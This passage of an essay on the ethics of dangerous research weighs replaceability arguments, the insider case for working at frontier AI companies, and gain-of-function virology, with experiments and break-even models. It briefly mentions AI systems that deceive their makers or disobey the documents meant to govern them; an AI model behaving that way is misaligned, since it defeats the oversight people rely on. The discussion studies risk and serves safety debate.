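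Small effects can also build on one another in what Glover called a spiral. When people lose confidence in a currency, they sell it, its value drops, and more people lose confidence. Resignations might work the same way. If every two resignations lead on average to one more, a single resignation eventually results in an average of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 departures, including the first, which is why the fourth row of the table shows twice the effect of the first row. Replacements would also become harder to find as more people left. But nobody has measured how many further resignations each one causes, and Glover warned that it is usually impossible to tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow.

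### Whether an act that changes nothing can be wrong

Suppose instead that the replacement would do exactly the same work, so refusing would affect no one else. Most people would still blame a hired killer who said that another killer would have taken the contract. Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for his part in the fraud at the energy company Enron, judged himself the same way. If he had refused, he said, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes the remark in a study of how people behave when their own choice probably won't matter.

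Parfit argued that people can be blamed in such cases. In his example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Each can say that their own shot made no difference because the victim would have died anyway. If that excused them, neither would have done anything wrong, which Parfit thought absurd. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes nobody worse off by itself. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

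Parfit applied the same idea to effects too small to feel. In his example, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount nobody could notice, and once all of them have pressed, the victims are in agony. Parfit thought each torturer acts just as wrongly as if he had tortured one victim by himself. Kagan (2011) describes the general problem for consequentialists that the results are bad if enough people do something, yet no individual's act seems to change them.

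Parfit's principle applies more easily to the people who work in a dangerous field than to a researcher and a possible replacement. Both of his gunmen fire, but a replacement who never gets the job has done nothing. One could still blame the researcher by counting the willing replacement as part of the group. A simpler answer is that people are responsible for the harm they cause, even if someone else was ready to cause it. Most of us believe this about the hired killer, but a strict consequentialist might not.

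Parfit thought it was sometimes right to cause a harm that would have happened anyway. In another of his examples, someone has drunk poison and will die painfully within minutes. You will also die unless a bystander does something that saves you but kills the poisoned person at once. Parfit thought the bystander should do it, because the poisoned person loses almost nothing and you gain your life. By the same reasoning, a researcher might be right to join dangerous work that nobody can stop, if joining brings a large benefit to other people. The researcher would have to show that the benefit is real, and could not rely on replaceability alone.

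Asking what would happen if everyone behaved as the researcher does is not much help, because the answer depends on how fully one describes the behaviour. Glover took this point from the philosopher David Lyons. If every qualified scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result might be terrible. But if every scientist took such a job only when an equally good scientist would otherwise take it, there would be no more weapons than before.

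### George the chemist

The best-known case for refusing anyway comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), he imagines a young chemist called George who is in poor health and cannot find work. George's wife has to support the family, and their small children suffer as a result. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will otherwise go to someone without those scruples, who would probably pursue the research "with greater zeal".

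According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Williams argued that a utilitarian would have to tell George to take the job and would find that answer obvious, but Williams himself thought it was wrong.

Williams accepted that George could foresee what the other chemist would do, but he held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, not for what others do. Under utilitarianism, we are as responsible for what we could have prevented as for what we do, so other people's plans can determine what we ought to do. If someone else is eager to make weapons, George has to make them himself, even though he has built part of his life around opposing them. Williams thought it absurd to ask a person to set aside their deepest commitments whenever the utilitarian calculation required it, and called this an attack on their integrity.

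Williams also did not think that side effects gave a utilitarian much reason to say George should refuse the job. If taking the job really is best, George's guilt about it is irrational by utilitarian standards and should count for little or nothing. Williams doubted that George would set much of an example, since he held no public position and other people had probably made up their minds already. He disagreed with Glover, who thought that even an ordinary scientist's refusal might do a little good.

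Glover objected that a person who puts their integrity first may avoid personal guilt while other people suffer as a result. If George's refusal leads to deadlier weapons, the fact that he did not make them does not help the victims. Glover compared putting integrity first to a principle in one of Alexander Solzhenitsyn's novels, that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. He admired people who live by this principle, but thought we could admire someone's character without believing their decision was right.

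This objection depends on the rival being more zealous than George, so that George's refusal would make things worse. If the rival would do exactly the same work, George could refuse without increasing the danger to the people the weapons might kill, and his strongest reason to accept would be his family's need for money. Refusal is therefore harder to justify in Williams's case than in one where the replacement would do the same work.

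Integrity may not give every worried researcher a reason to leave. Williams's argument gives George a reason to refuse the job because he opposed the weapons before anyone offered it to him. But Williams also listed a career and "one's own genius" among the things people can be committed to. An AI researcher who has built a life around the science, and has only recently begun to fear where it leads, would also be giving up a commitment by resigning.

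### Experiments with mice and charity

Falk and his colleagues tested whether people behave worse when they can tell themselves that their choice won't matter. They offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each to agree to the killing of healthy young mice. Any mouse saved would live for about two years in good conditions. Participants first watched a video of mice dying in gas. All the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died without the experiment, but participants learned this only afterwards.

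Some participants each decided the fate of one mouse. The rest were in groups of eight with eight mice, and chose at the same time without seeing one another's choices. If even one member of a group took the money, all eight mice died. A second experiment replaced each mouse with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer, so each group of eight had a joint donation of €120.

| Choice | Took the €10 when deciding alone | Took the €10 in a group of eight |
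|---|---|---|
| Let mice die | 46.0% | 58.6% |
| Cancel a donation | 39.7% | 58.3% |

At least one person took the money in every group, so all the mice in the group version died and the charity received nothing from the groups that chose simultaneously. The difference in the mouse experiment could conceivably be due to chance (p = 0.04), but the difference in the charity experiment was larger and the evidence for it was stronger (p = 0.004).

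In both experiments, people who thought their own choice was less likely to matter were more likely to take the money. The researchers asked about beliefs only after the choice, so participants could have adopted the belief as an excuse. To check, Falk and colleagues asked 87 people who had not taken part in the charity experiment to predict how often a group member's choice would be decisive. Their average prediction was about the same as the participants' own. Both were far above the true chance of roughly 0.2%, so participants were even less likely to affect the outcome than they thought. Self-deception therefore does not seem to explain much of the result.

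Some people refused to use the excuse. Of those in the mouse experiment who were certain that their choice would not matter, 17.9% still turned down the money. In the charity experiment the figure was 17.7%, but that was only three people out of 17.

These experiments resemble dangerous research more closely than the staged seizure does, because one person was enough to fetch help for the seizure, but a person who refused the €10 could not save the mice alone, just as one researcher cannot make a field safe by leaving. But once one member of a group had taken the money, further selfish choices did no more harm, whereas each extra researcher in a dangerous field usually adds to the risk. Some participants may also have thought it unfair to go without money that others were taking. €10 is a small temptation, so the percentages are little guide to how many researchers would give up a career.

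### When everyone relies on the argument

The replaceability argument can become true because people believe it. Falk and colleagues explain how with a simple model. Let *c* be how much a person minds the deaths of the eight mice, measured in multiples of the value they place on €10, and let *p* be the chance that the other seven members will all refuse the money. Someone who cares only about consequences takes the money if

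*c* ≤ 1/*p*

A person deciding alone has *p* = 1, and takes the money only if it is worth at least as much to them as the mice. Suppose instead that each of the other seven members has a 90% chance of refusing. Then *p*, the chance that all seven refuse, is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so even someone who values the mice at twice the money will take it. Once such people take the money, the chance that each member refuses might fall to 70%. That lowers *p* to 8% and gives more people a reason to take the money, because only someone who values the mice at more than twelve times the money would still refuse.

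The charity experiment showed signs of this process. Participants unexpectedly had to choose again after learning whether anyone in their group had cancelled the donation. The share who took the money rose from 58.3% to 70.8% in the groups that chose simultaneously, but hardly changed among people who decided alone.

In another version, group members chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Once one person had taken the money, almost everyone after them took it too. In the first round, 43.3% of the people who chose first took it, about the same share as among people deciding alone. In the second round, after nearly every group had lost its donation, 76.7% of them did.

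Companies racing to build more powerful AI may each believe that if they stopped, their rivals would build it anyway, and may cite the rivals' continued work as proof. But the rivals may be continuing for the same reason. Similarly, researchers may stay in their jobs because they think applicants would replace them, while the applicants accept jobs because they think someone else would take them. The prediction that someone else will do the work is then correct, but it would become false if enough people stopped acting on it.

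In this model, one person's refusal would not necessarily break the pattern. When nearly everyone else has given up, *p* is close to zero and a lone refusal does almost nothing. Parfit thought that a person in this position who does the best they can alone may still fail to do what they ought, if they could have persuaded a group to act together and achieve something better. A company that offers to pause if its rivals also pause is trying to bring about this kind of joint action.

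Social norms may also limit how far people use the excuse. The economists Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir studied situations in which someone who turns down a selfish opportunity knows that a competitor may take it instead. Their working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), reports that participants did not use the excuse when a social norm clearly classed the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. The published version (2023) says only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

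Falk's participants used the excuse even though many people would call it immoral to kill a mouse for €10. But nearly half took the money even when deciding alone, so there may not have been a firm norm against it. If norms do matter, a researcher who publicly refuses dangerous work could make it harder for others to treat the work as acceptable, an effect the worked example leaves out. Frontier AI research has no settled norm of this kind because researchers still disagree about whether the work is wrong.

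## The argument that continuing does more good than stopping

Researchers who think their work does good on balance can defend it without claiming that someone else would do it anyway. Virologists mostly argue that the benefits of their research exceed its risks. Worried employees of frontier AI companies rely mostly on the insider argument, that careful people make a dangerous field safer by working in it.

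### What gain-of-function research was meant to deliver

Defenders of gain-of-function research expect it to help health authorities spot dangerous viruses in nature, decide which vaccines to prepare and understand how viruses adapt to new hosts. In 2018 Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, proposed an experiment with these aims on H7N9, a bird flu virus that had infected nearly 1,600 people since 2013 and killed about 600. Sutton had found that the virus sometimes spread between ferrets in neighbouring cages and picked up new mutations on the way. He wanted to put those mutations into the virus and see whether they made it spread more easily. If they did, anyone who found the same mutations in a wild virus would know that the risk of a pandemic had risen.

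The review took three years and ended in a refusal, according to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*. NIH officials let Sutton use only a weakened strain, which he studied in laboratory dishes and not in ferrets. He found mutations that changed the virus, but he still doesn't know whether they would help it spread. The refusal therefore limited what he could learn, but it is much less clear whether it led to any deaths. Human infections with H7N9 had already dwindled after China began vaccinating chickens against it in 2017, and the vaccination didn't depend on knowing about Sutton's mutations.

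The H5N1 experiments of 2011 are a better test, because scientists have had more than a decade to use the results. Sutton told Undark that when a new H5N1 virus appears, researchers now check its hemagglutinin, the surface protein in which both teams found the important mutations. Viruses with such mutations get priority for vaccine development and risk assessment. Marc Lipsitch doubted that the results apply outside the laboratory, since wild viruses face different pressures and may evolve along a different path. He also said the experiments had produced no new information that anyone could have used to develop countermeasures against H5N1 in people. Sutton replied to the first point that the exact mutations matter less than what they do to the virus. The two teams had found different mutations with similar effects.

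Sutton and Lipsitch may both be right. Sutton described a change in what scientists look for, which is a benefit only if it eventually leads to better vaccines or earlier warnings. Neither he nor the other defenders whom Undark interviewed named an outbreak that the knowledge had stopped. Such a success would be hard to recognise, because a prevented pandemic looks the same as one that was never going to happen. This difficulty makes the benefits uncertain, so it doesn't justify assuming that they are large.

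Some lists of benefits also include work that nobody disputes. In 2023 more than 100 scientists published a commentary with examples of useful gain-of-function research, including work on cancer treatments, hardier crops and microbes that clean up hazardous waste. These are benefits of altering organisms in general, so they cannot justify making a flu virus more transmissible.

Michael Imperiale, who had favoured publishing the H5N1 papers, thought scientists should first ask whether they need a given experiment and whether a safer one would do. He took the rarity of the most dangerous experiments as a sign that they are usually unnecessary. Lipsitch would accept some of them, such as research into how the virus that causes COVID-19 evades immunity, done when the virus was already infecting millions of people a day.

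### How large the benefits would have to be

Gryphon Scientific's 2016 assessment quantified the risks of gain-of-function research but described the benefits mainly in words, so nobody could calculate the net benefit from it. Readers can still work out how large the benefits would need to be to outweigh the risks.

Gryphon's range for the chance of an accidental pandemic is 0.002% to 0.1% a year. If an equally deadly natural pandemic has a 3% chance of occurring each year, the research breaks even if it prevents about one in 1,500 of the expected deaths from natural pandemics (0.002 ÷ 3) at the low end of Gryphon's range, or one in 30 at the high end. If the laboratory virus would kill ten times as many people as a natural one, the research must prevent between one in 150 and one in three of the expected deaths from natural pandemics to break even.

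A modest improvement in vaccines could meet the lowest of these requirements, but it is hard to imagine any set of ferret experiments meeting the highest. The calculation should also count only benefits that safer research could not have provided. If health authorities could get most of the protection by stockpiling H5N1 vaccine, as Imperiale suggested, only the rest counts as a benefit of the experiments. The calculation also leaves out deliberate misuse, which would raise the requirement further.

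### Selgelid's conditions for imposing the risk

Even if the expected benefits outweighed the expected harms, that would not settle whether scientists may expose other people to the risk. During the federal funding pause, NIH commissioned an ethical analysis from Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia. In *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), he proposed eight principles for judging a study.

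| Principle | A study is more acceptable if |
|---|---|
| Research imperative | It addresses an important question |
| Proportionality | It will probably answer that question, and its benefits will probably outweigh its risks |
| Minimization of risks | No safer research would be as useful, and the scientists have taken reasonable precautions |
| Manageability of risks | People could manage the risks that remain |
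| Justice | The risks do not fall on people who are unlikely to benefit, and anyone harmed receives compensation |
| Good governance | The decision reflects the public's own values and attitude to risk |
| Evidence | Good evidence supports the decision, including evidence of what the public wants |
| International outlook | Other countries have had a say and accept it |

The break-even calculation applies only to the second principle. Justice, good governance and international outlook concern the people who bear the risk, and gain-of-function research does badly on all three. An accident in Wisconsin or Rotterdam could kill people in countries that had no part in the decision and might never receive a vaccine developed from the research. Selgelid found a clear consensus in the literature that the public should be more involved in decisions about the research, partly because it is wrong for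 scientists to impose serious risks on people who have neither consented nor had a say.

Selgelid treated each principle as a scale rather than a test that every study must pass, so a study could do well on some and badly on others. He wrote that people should be more willing to accept unmanageable risks when the expected benefit is greater. This approach suits hard cases, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever applies it. Sutton's proposal had in its favour that it addressed an important question, which the safer version that NIH allowed could not answer. It also carried a small risk of a pandemic that might be impossible to contain. Two committees could apply all eight principles honestly and still disagree about whether to approve it.

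### The benefits of AI, now or later

Dario Amodei makes the most ambitious claims about the benefits of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he has personal experience of the harm delay can do.

These benefits would be a reason to build advanced AI at some point, but a reason to build it as soon as possible only if waiting would do more harm than good. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025, estimated both in a March 2026 essay. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If safe superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay means an extra 0.75% chance that the average person alive today dies before it arrives. The delay also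 gives researchers another year to make superintelligence safe. For people alive today, the wait is worthwhile if that year lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, also did the calculation for humanity as a whole. He assumed that other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, have a 0.1% chance each year of destroying humanity's future. On that assumption, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the AI risk by only about 0.1 percentage points. He thought researchers could easily achieve this for at least the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

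The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2026 analysis Carlsmith discusses, was less willing to accept delay. He considered only the interests of people alive now and put their average risk of death at 2.5% a year, so each year of delay had to achieve about three times as much. Even so, he thought a delay of a few years could be worthwhile. Someone who wants AI to cure diseases therefore has good reason to want it built, but also to accept a short delay if the risk is anywhere near 10% and safety research is making progress.

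Carlsmith drew a stronger conclusion when he announced his move to Anthropic. He wrote that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify any company developing it, and that this is probably true even for someone who cares only about themselves. The only good justification he could see was that somebody else might build it anyway. For people who hold this view, the case for working at a frontier AI company depends on the insider argument.

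### The insider argument at its strongest

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need for safety research on the most capable models as a major reason the company exists. Some dangers, such as a system that deceives its makers, may appear only in models nearly as capable as people. Some safety methods also need large models. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the truth. Researchers need to see how such methods change as models grow. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will need those models to prove it. An organisation that refused to build frontier models might study only systems too weak to show the problems that matter.

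Amodei also argues that Anthropic can influence its competitors, in what he calls a "race to the top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and they compete with it for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. In this way, a careful company could reduce the risk from other companies' AI as well as its own.

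*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) makes the same argument, but with a much darker view of the company. Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that AI destroys humanity's future, and a serious chance that Anthropic plays an important part in that. But he also thinks frontier companies can do some valuable things better than outsiders can, such as demonstrating alarming behaviour in their newest models, setting an example for testing them, and telling governments what is happening with an authority that outside critics lack. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he adds that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

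Evan Hubinger's statement of September 2026 shows how little confidence the argument requires. He put the risk of extinction at more than 10% and said there was no plan yet for superintelligence. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he also said that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve the problem. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that he considered the current risks low, so his estimate does not describe the systems already on sale.

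Hubinger can believe all of this and stay without contradicting himself. The insider argument is that a world with the careful company is safer than one without it, which could be true even if both are terrifying. But his statement weakens one part of the argument, because the careful company's good intentions will help very little if it reaches superintelligence first and doesn't know how to control it.

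Amodei is more hopeful and believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei's hope depends on a plan that Hubinger says Anthropic does not yet have.

### The break-even

A careful company affects the risk in two opposite ways. By competing, it may push its rivals to move faster and take less care. If it is leading at the decisive moment, when somebody is about to build superintelligence, it may handle that moment better than a rival would. Let *a* be the number of percentage points that its competing adds to the risk, *q* its chance of leading, and *c* the number of points by which its leading would cut the risk, compared with a rival's leading. The company lowers the risk overall if

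*q* × *c* > *a*, or equivalently *c* > *a*/*q*

Suppose the company adds 1 percentage point to the risk and has a 30% chance of leading. To reduce the risk overall, it must cut it by more than 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3 points, when it leads. The cut has to be larger than the harm because the harm happens in every case and the cut in only 30% of them. The table shows other possibilities, assuming the risk would be 10% without the company.

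| Points added by competing | Chance of leading | Cut needed if it leads | What that means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3.3 points | From 11% to 7.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 10 points | From 11% to 1% |
| 1 | 60% | 1.7 points | From 11% to 9.3% |
| 2 | 60% | 3.3 points | From 12% to 8.7% |
| 3 | 30% | 10 points | From 13% to 3% |
| 5 | 30% | 16.7 points | Impossible, since the whole risk is 15% |

A company that cares about safety might build faster to improve its chance of leading. The first and fourth rows show why this may not help. If doubling that chance also doubles the harm from competing, the company needs the same cut as before. Amodei thinks the race to the top works better for the leading company, but he acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field.

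The formula leaves out any good the company does that doesn't depend on its leading. If its published research and its example reduce the risk by half a point whoever leads, the cut needed in the first row falls from 3.3 points to 1.7. If they reduce the risk by more than one point, the company does good on balance even if it never leads. The race to the top, if it works, could therefore matter more than whether the company leads.

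The formula also assumes that somebody will race. In Carlsmith's example of two rival countries, the chance of human extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the first country expects its rival to rush, it has a reason to rush too, but if it expects its rival to go slowly, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a situation in game theory where each side does best by cooperating as long as it trusts the other to cooperate.

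The same invented figures can describe a careful company and its less careful rival, with a risk of 50% if the careful company leads and 60% if the rival does. If the careful company has a 30% chance of leading, the average risk is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 60% = 57%, 3 points lower than if it left the field to the rival. But suppose that by joining the race it removed a 6% chance that everyone would go slowly, which would have cut the risk to 10%. The risk without it would then have been 0.94 × 60% + 0.06 × 10% = 57%, so its joining did not lower the risk. A company could do as much good by making restraint more likely as by leading. For someone deciding whether to work there, the company's effect on the chance of a general slowdown may matter more than its place in the race.

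### Does a careful company speed up the race?

Nobody has measured *a*, and the people who estimate it usually have a stake in the answer. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 document, Matuschak objected that the document omitted the incentives of the company's founders, funders and staff, who would all have reasons to accelerate. He also objected that it lacked an explanation of why other companies would take notice of Anthropic's safety work. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was now winning the race it was warning about.

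Amodei's race to the top addresses the question about other companies by describing how good practices might spread. His evidence is mostly his own experience with recruits, though, and a rival that becomes interested in a practice may not adopt it. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In an early example, Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, but waited to sell it until the gap between Claude and the best public systems was smaller. This is evidence of restraint when the company was small, but weaker evidence of how it behaves as a leader with much more to lose.

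Amodei argues for slowing down because he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. If so, a company that shortens that period by a year or two could greatly increase the risk. He could reply that speeding up AI in 2023 did less harm, because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weaker models of that time. Getting today's more informative models a year earlier would not necessarily have left less time to study them. But that reply doesn't justify competing hard now, which is more dangerous than it was then because, by his own account, the time that remains is the most valuable.

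Carlsmith has considered whether a worried company should leave the race. A company that is ahead could "burn a lead", meaning slow down to work on safety, but only until its competitors catch up. That may not take long if every company is racing for a lead. Dropping out would free resources for safety research that everyone could use, but the remaining companies would still pose the danger. When he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith did not think it should shut down on its own, partly because some competitors seem determined to continue whatever anyone else does. He thought there might come a time when it should drop out, and wished he were more confident that it would do so.

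### People who have not agreed to the risk

Almost none of the people whom a frontier AI company might kill have agreed to the risk. Carlsmith joined one of the companies imposing this risk, although he thinks no private company should be in a position to impose it on every living human.

A defender of continuing can answer that the public has not agreed to the rivals' risks either. If the careful company reduces the total risk, everyone is safer than they would have been, including people who have never heard of the company. On this view, the company does not need the public's permission, just as someone who grabs the wheel of a runaway bus does not need the passengers' permission.

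This reply works only if the company reduces the total risk, and the company itself makes that calculation. An emergency also excuses a person from asking permission because there is no time, whereas Anthropic has existed for years and its leaders often speak to governments. Selgelid's principle of good governance would require the decision to reflect the public's attitude to risk, not that of people who chose to work on AI. Insiders cannot get the consent of eight billion people, but they can support laws that would let the public refuse. Carlsmith says he supports efforts to ensure that no company can impose this kind of risk, and thinks Anthropic should be ready to join a general halt. An insider who made the same argument while opposing such laws would have no good answer to the objection.

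### Insiders whose views change

People who join a company to make it safer may gradually come to see things as it does. Their new colleagues are intelligent and sincere, and most have already decided that the company does good. Small shifts in judgement are enough to change whether a newcomer thinks the company's work is justified. If someone comes to think that the company's chance of leading is 40% rather than 30%, and that it adds 0.8 points to the risk rather than 1, the cut in risk it must make as leader to offset what it adds falls from 3.3 points to 2, even if nothing about the company has changed.

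Carlsmith planned for this. He had published his main views on AI risk before joining Anthropic, intended to stay in touch with people who disagreed with the company, and arranged to keep writing on most subjects without its approval. If he found he could not write freely, he would see that as a strong reason to leave. He also meant to manage his finances so that he could comfortably resign.

He refused, however, to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues'. That is reasonable, since he might learn something at Anthropic that outsiders don't know. But learning from his colleagues and simply absorbing their views may feel the same to him. His earlier writing helps other people more than it helps him, because they can compare what he believed in 2025 with what he says later and ask what evidence changed his mind.

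### Safety work that makes AI more capable

Apart from capabilities research, Anthropic does two kinds of alignment research. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tests whether those methods work and tries to find out what models are really doing.

Alignment capabilities research causes the most argument. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people prefer. This makes the model less likely to give harmful advice, but also much more useful and easier to sell. A researcher who develops such a method for safety reasons may therefore help fund the next, more dangerous model.

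Anthropic replies that later safety methods would have been impossible without this method, and that better-behaved models can help with alignment research. It also argues that companies will invest more in safety if it makes their products more valuable. Carlsmith thinks some people in the field have been too wary of safety work that might also speed up capabilities, although he sees arguments on both sides. Anthropic's reply is persuasive for methods that will still work on much more capable systems, but weaker for methods that only make current models pleasant to use, because these could bring superintelligence closer without helping anyone control it.

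### Safety staff and capabilities staff

Whether someone should work at a company depends on more than whether the company does good on balance. Carlsmith thinks we should assume by default that employees strengthen whatever their employer is already doing, so people at a harmful organisation usually do harm. But he also thinks some people he knows are right to work on AI safety at companies he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. He names Hubinger as one of the people at Anthropic whose work seems worthwhile whether or not the company does good overall.

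The break-even formula shows why. Safety staff mainly increase *c*, the amount by which the company would cut the risk if it led. If a safety researcher increases *c* by 0.1 points and the company has a 30% chance of leading, the expected risk falls by 0.03 points, even if the company as a whole makes things worse. The researcher would have to subtract the risk added by any extra speed their work gives the company, and by any undeserved public trust it gains by employing respected safety researchers.

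Capabilities staff mainly increase their company's chance of leading, but they also intensify the race. Suppose a researcher raises the chance of leading by 0.1 percentage points, and the company would cut the risk by 5 points if it led. The benefit is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 points, and the researcher does net harm if their contribution to the race raises the risk by more than that. If the company would be no better than its rivals at controlling superintelligence, only the harm remains. Capabilities researchers who make the insider argument are therefore relying on their safety colleagues to succeed. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan is a good reason for more people to do safety work like his, but it makes the argument weaker for anyone whose job is to make the models more powerful.

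Having "safety" in a job title doesn't guarantee that the work will help. Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. He acknowledged an important objection, that most of the danger comes from AI systems that would disobey such a document however well it was written. He decided the work was worth trying, but was not sure he was right to join.

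## Curiosity, careers and money

A researcher may have a sound justification for continuing dangerous work, meaning a reason that would make it permissible, and still be doing it for other reasons. Someone who justifies building AI by saying that rivals would build it anyway may be staying because they love the problem, have trained for nothing else or would lose a lot of money by leaving. People seldom offer motives like these as moral reasons, because hardly anyone believes that a good salary makes it permissible to risk a pandemic, but having a selfish motive doesn't make a person's justification wrong.

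### A "technically sweet" problem

In 1949 a committee of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, advised the US government against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. By 1951 Oppenheimer had stopped objecting. At his 1954 security clearance hearing, he explained that the 1949 programme had made little technical sense, but the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue with it. He said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only once it works.

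The committee's objections had been partly moral, and a better design did not answer those. But Oppenheimer's testimony is an unreliable guide to his motives. The Korean War had begun in the meantime and changed many people's minds about weapons. He was also defending himself against officials who thought his opposition disloyal, so he had good reason to describe his change of mind as a technical matter.

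*The New York Times* reported in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, but that he had stopped by the time he left Google. This kind of curiosity differs from the commitment to science for its own sake on Daniel Eth's list. Researchers with that commitment have considered the danger and think knowledge is worth it, while Oppenheimer was describing people who put off deciding whether it is. Anyone with the "engineering mindset" that Nathan and Hyams found also risks putting off that decision.

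### Why virologists stayed or left

Gryphon Scientific, the firm that assessed gain-of-function research during the federal funding pause, interviewed 86 people for that work. They included graduate students, postdoctoral fellows and laboratory heads who studied flu viruses and coronaviruses, as well as scientists in other fields and representatives of government and industry. *Additional Interview Data* (Meyer and Casagrande, 2016) describes what the interviewees said about their careers.

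Some flu and coronavirus researchers planned to stay in the field whatever the government decided, because the subject fascinated them, they thought it mattered for public health, and it was what they knew how to do. Many others said the controversy and the pause had made them much less keen to continue working on these viruses, even without gain-of-function experiments. Both groups included students, postdocs and laboratory heads.

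| Reason for reluctance | What the interviewees described |
|---|---|
| Further funding pauses | A pause could stop a student from graduating or ruin a small laboratory with only one line of research |
| Regulatory burden | Safety documents and training take up much of a scientist's time, and assistants without laboratory experience cannot do them |
| Job prospects | Postdocs feared that universities would prefer candidates from less controversial fields |
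| Weaker research | Without gain-of-function methods, they expected to lose grants and publications to people who worked abroad or on other microbes |
| Public hostility | They found press coverage of their work demoralising, and colleagues were afraid to defend them |

None of the reasons is that the research might kill people, partly because Gryphon Scientific never asked about that. Its *Interview Guides for Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) cover laboratory safety in detail, including which respirators researchers wore, how they disposed of animal carcasses and whether they showered on the way out. One question was whether laboratory staff treated theft and misuse as a high priority. But the only question about career plans was whether the pause and the surrounding debate had changed researchers' or their students' interest in the work.

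The omission makes the interviewees' silence about danger weaker evidence, but still evidence. The interviewers let the conversation develop freely and asked about a debate over danger, so a researcher whom Marc Lipsitch had persuaded could easily have said so. But interviewees knew that the government would use Gryphon's assessment to decide its policy, so those who wanted the pause to end had a reason to stress the damage to careers and keep any fears to themselves. Gryphon was also unlikely to interview scientists who had left the field out of fear.

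One manager of a high-containment laboratory said that training researchers had taken 70% of her time in 2012 and now took about 5%, because new people had stopped joining. This was a single laboratory, but several laboratory heads also said that it had become harder to attract talented students. The controversy may not have been the only cause, since interviewees described money as tight for all new investigators.

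Gryphon asked about careers because more laboratories doing the research would mean more chances of an accident. By that measure, the loss of recruits made an accident less likely. But Meyer and Casagrande treated the loss mainly as a problem, and recommended that whoever wrote the next policy look for ways to reduce it.

### Reacting to rules and reacting to danger

The virologist Julie Pfeiffer informally polled graduate students and postdocs and published the results in January 2015, three months into the pause. According to Meyer and Casagrande, more than a quarter said they had become less likely to work on flu, SARS or MERS, 5% said more likely, and half had not changed their plans. Another 15% or so did not intend to study viruses at all. The poll covered the debate and the pause together, so its results don't distinguish students who had begun to fear a pandemic from those who feared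 unemployment.

In 2002 the US government began requiring laboratories to register any work with select agents, the microbes and toxins under special controls. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, later surveyed scientists about the rules. All 28 who responded had dropped at least one project involving a select agent because of the rules, and all knew colleagues who had done the same. All 28 had also ended or altered an international collaboration. Other scientists reportedly destroyed their microbe collections before the first registration. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* compares these findings with its own 2007 survey, which asked about changes scientists had made out of concern about misuse.

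| Who answered | What they were reacting to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 28 scientists in the Stimson survey | Rules on select agents | All dropped at least one project |
| 453 scientists in the 2007 survey who had worked with select agents | Concern that someone would misuse their research | 24% changed their work in some way |
| Students and postdocs in Pfeiffer's poll | The gain-of-function debate and the funding pause | Over 25% became less likely to work on these viruses |

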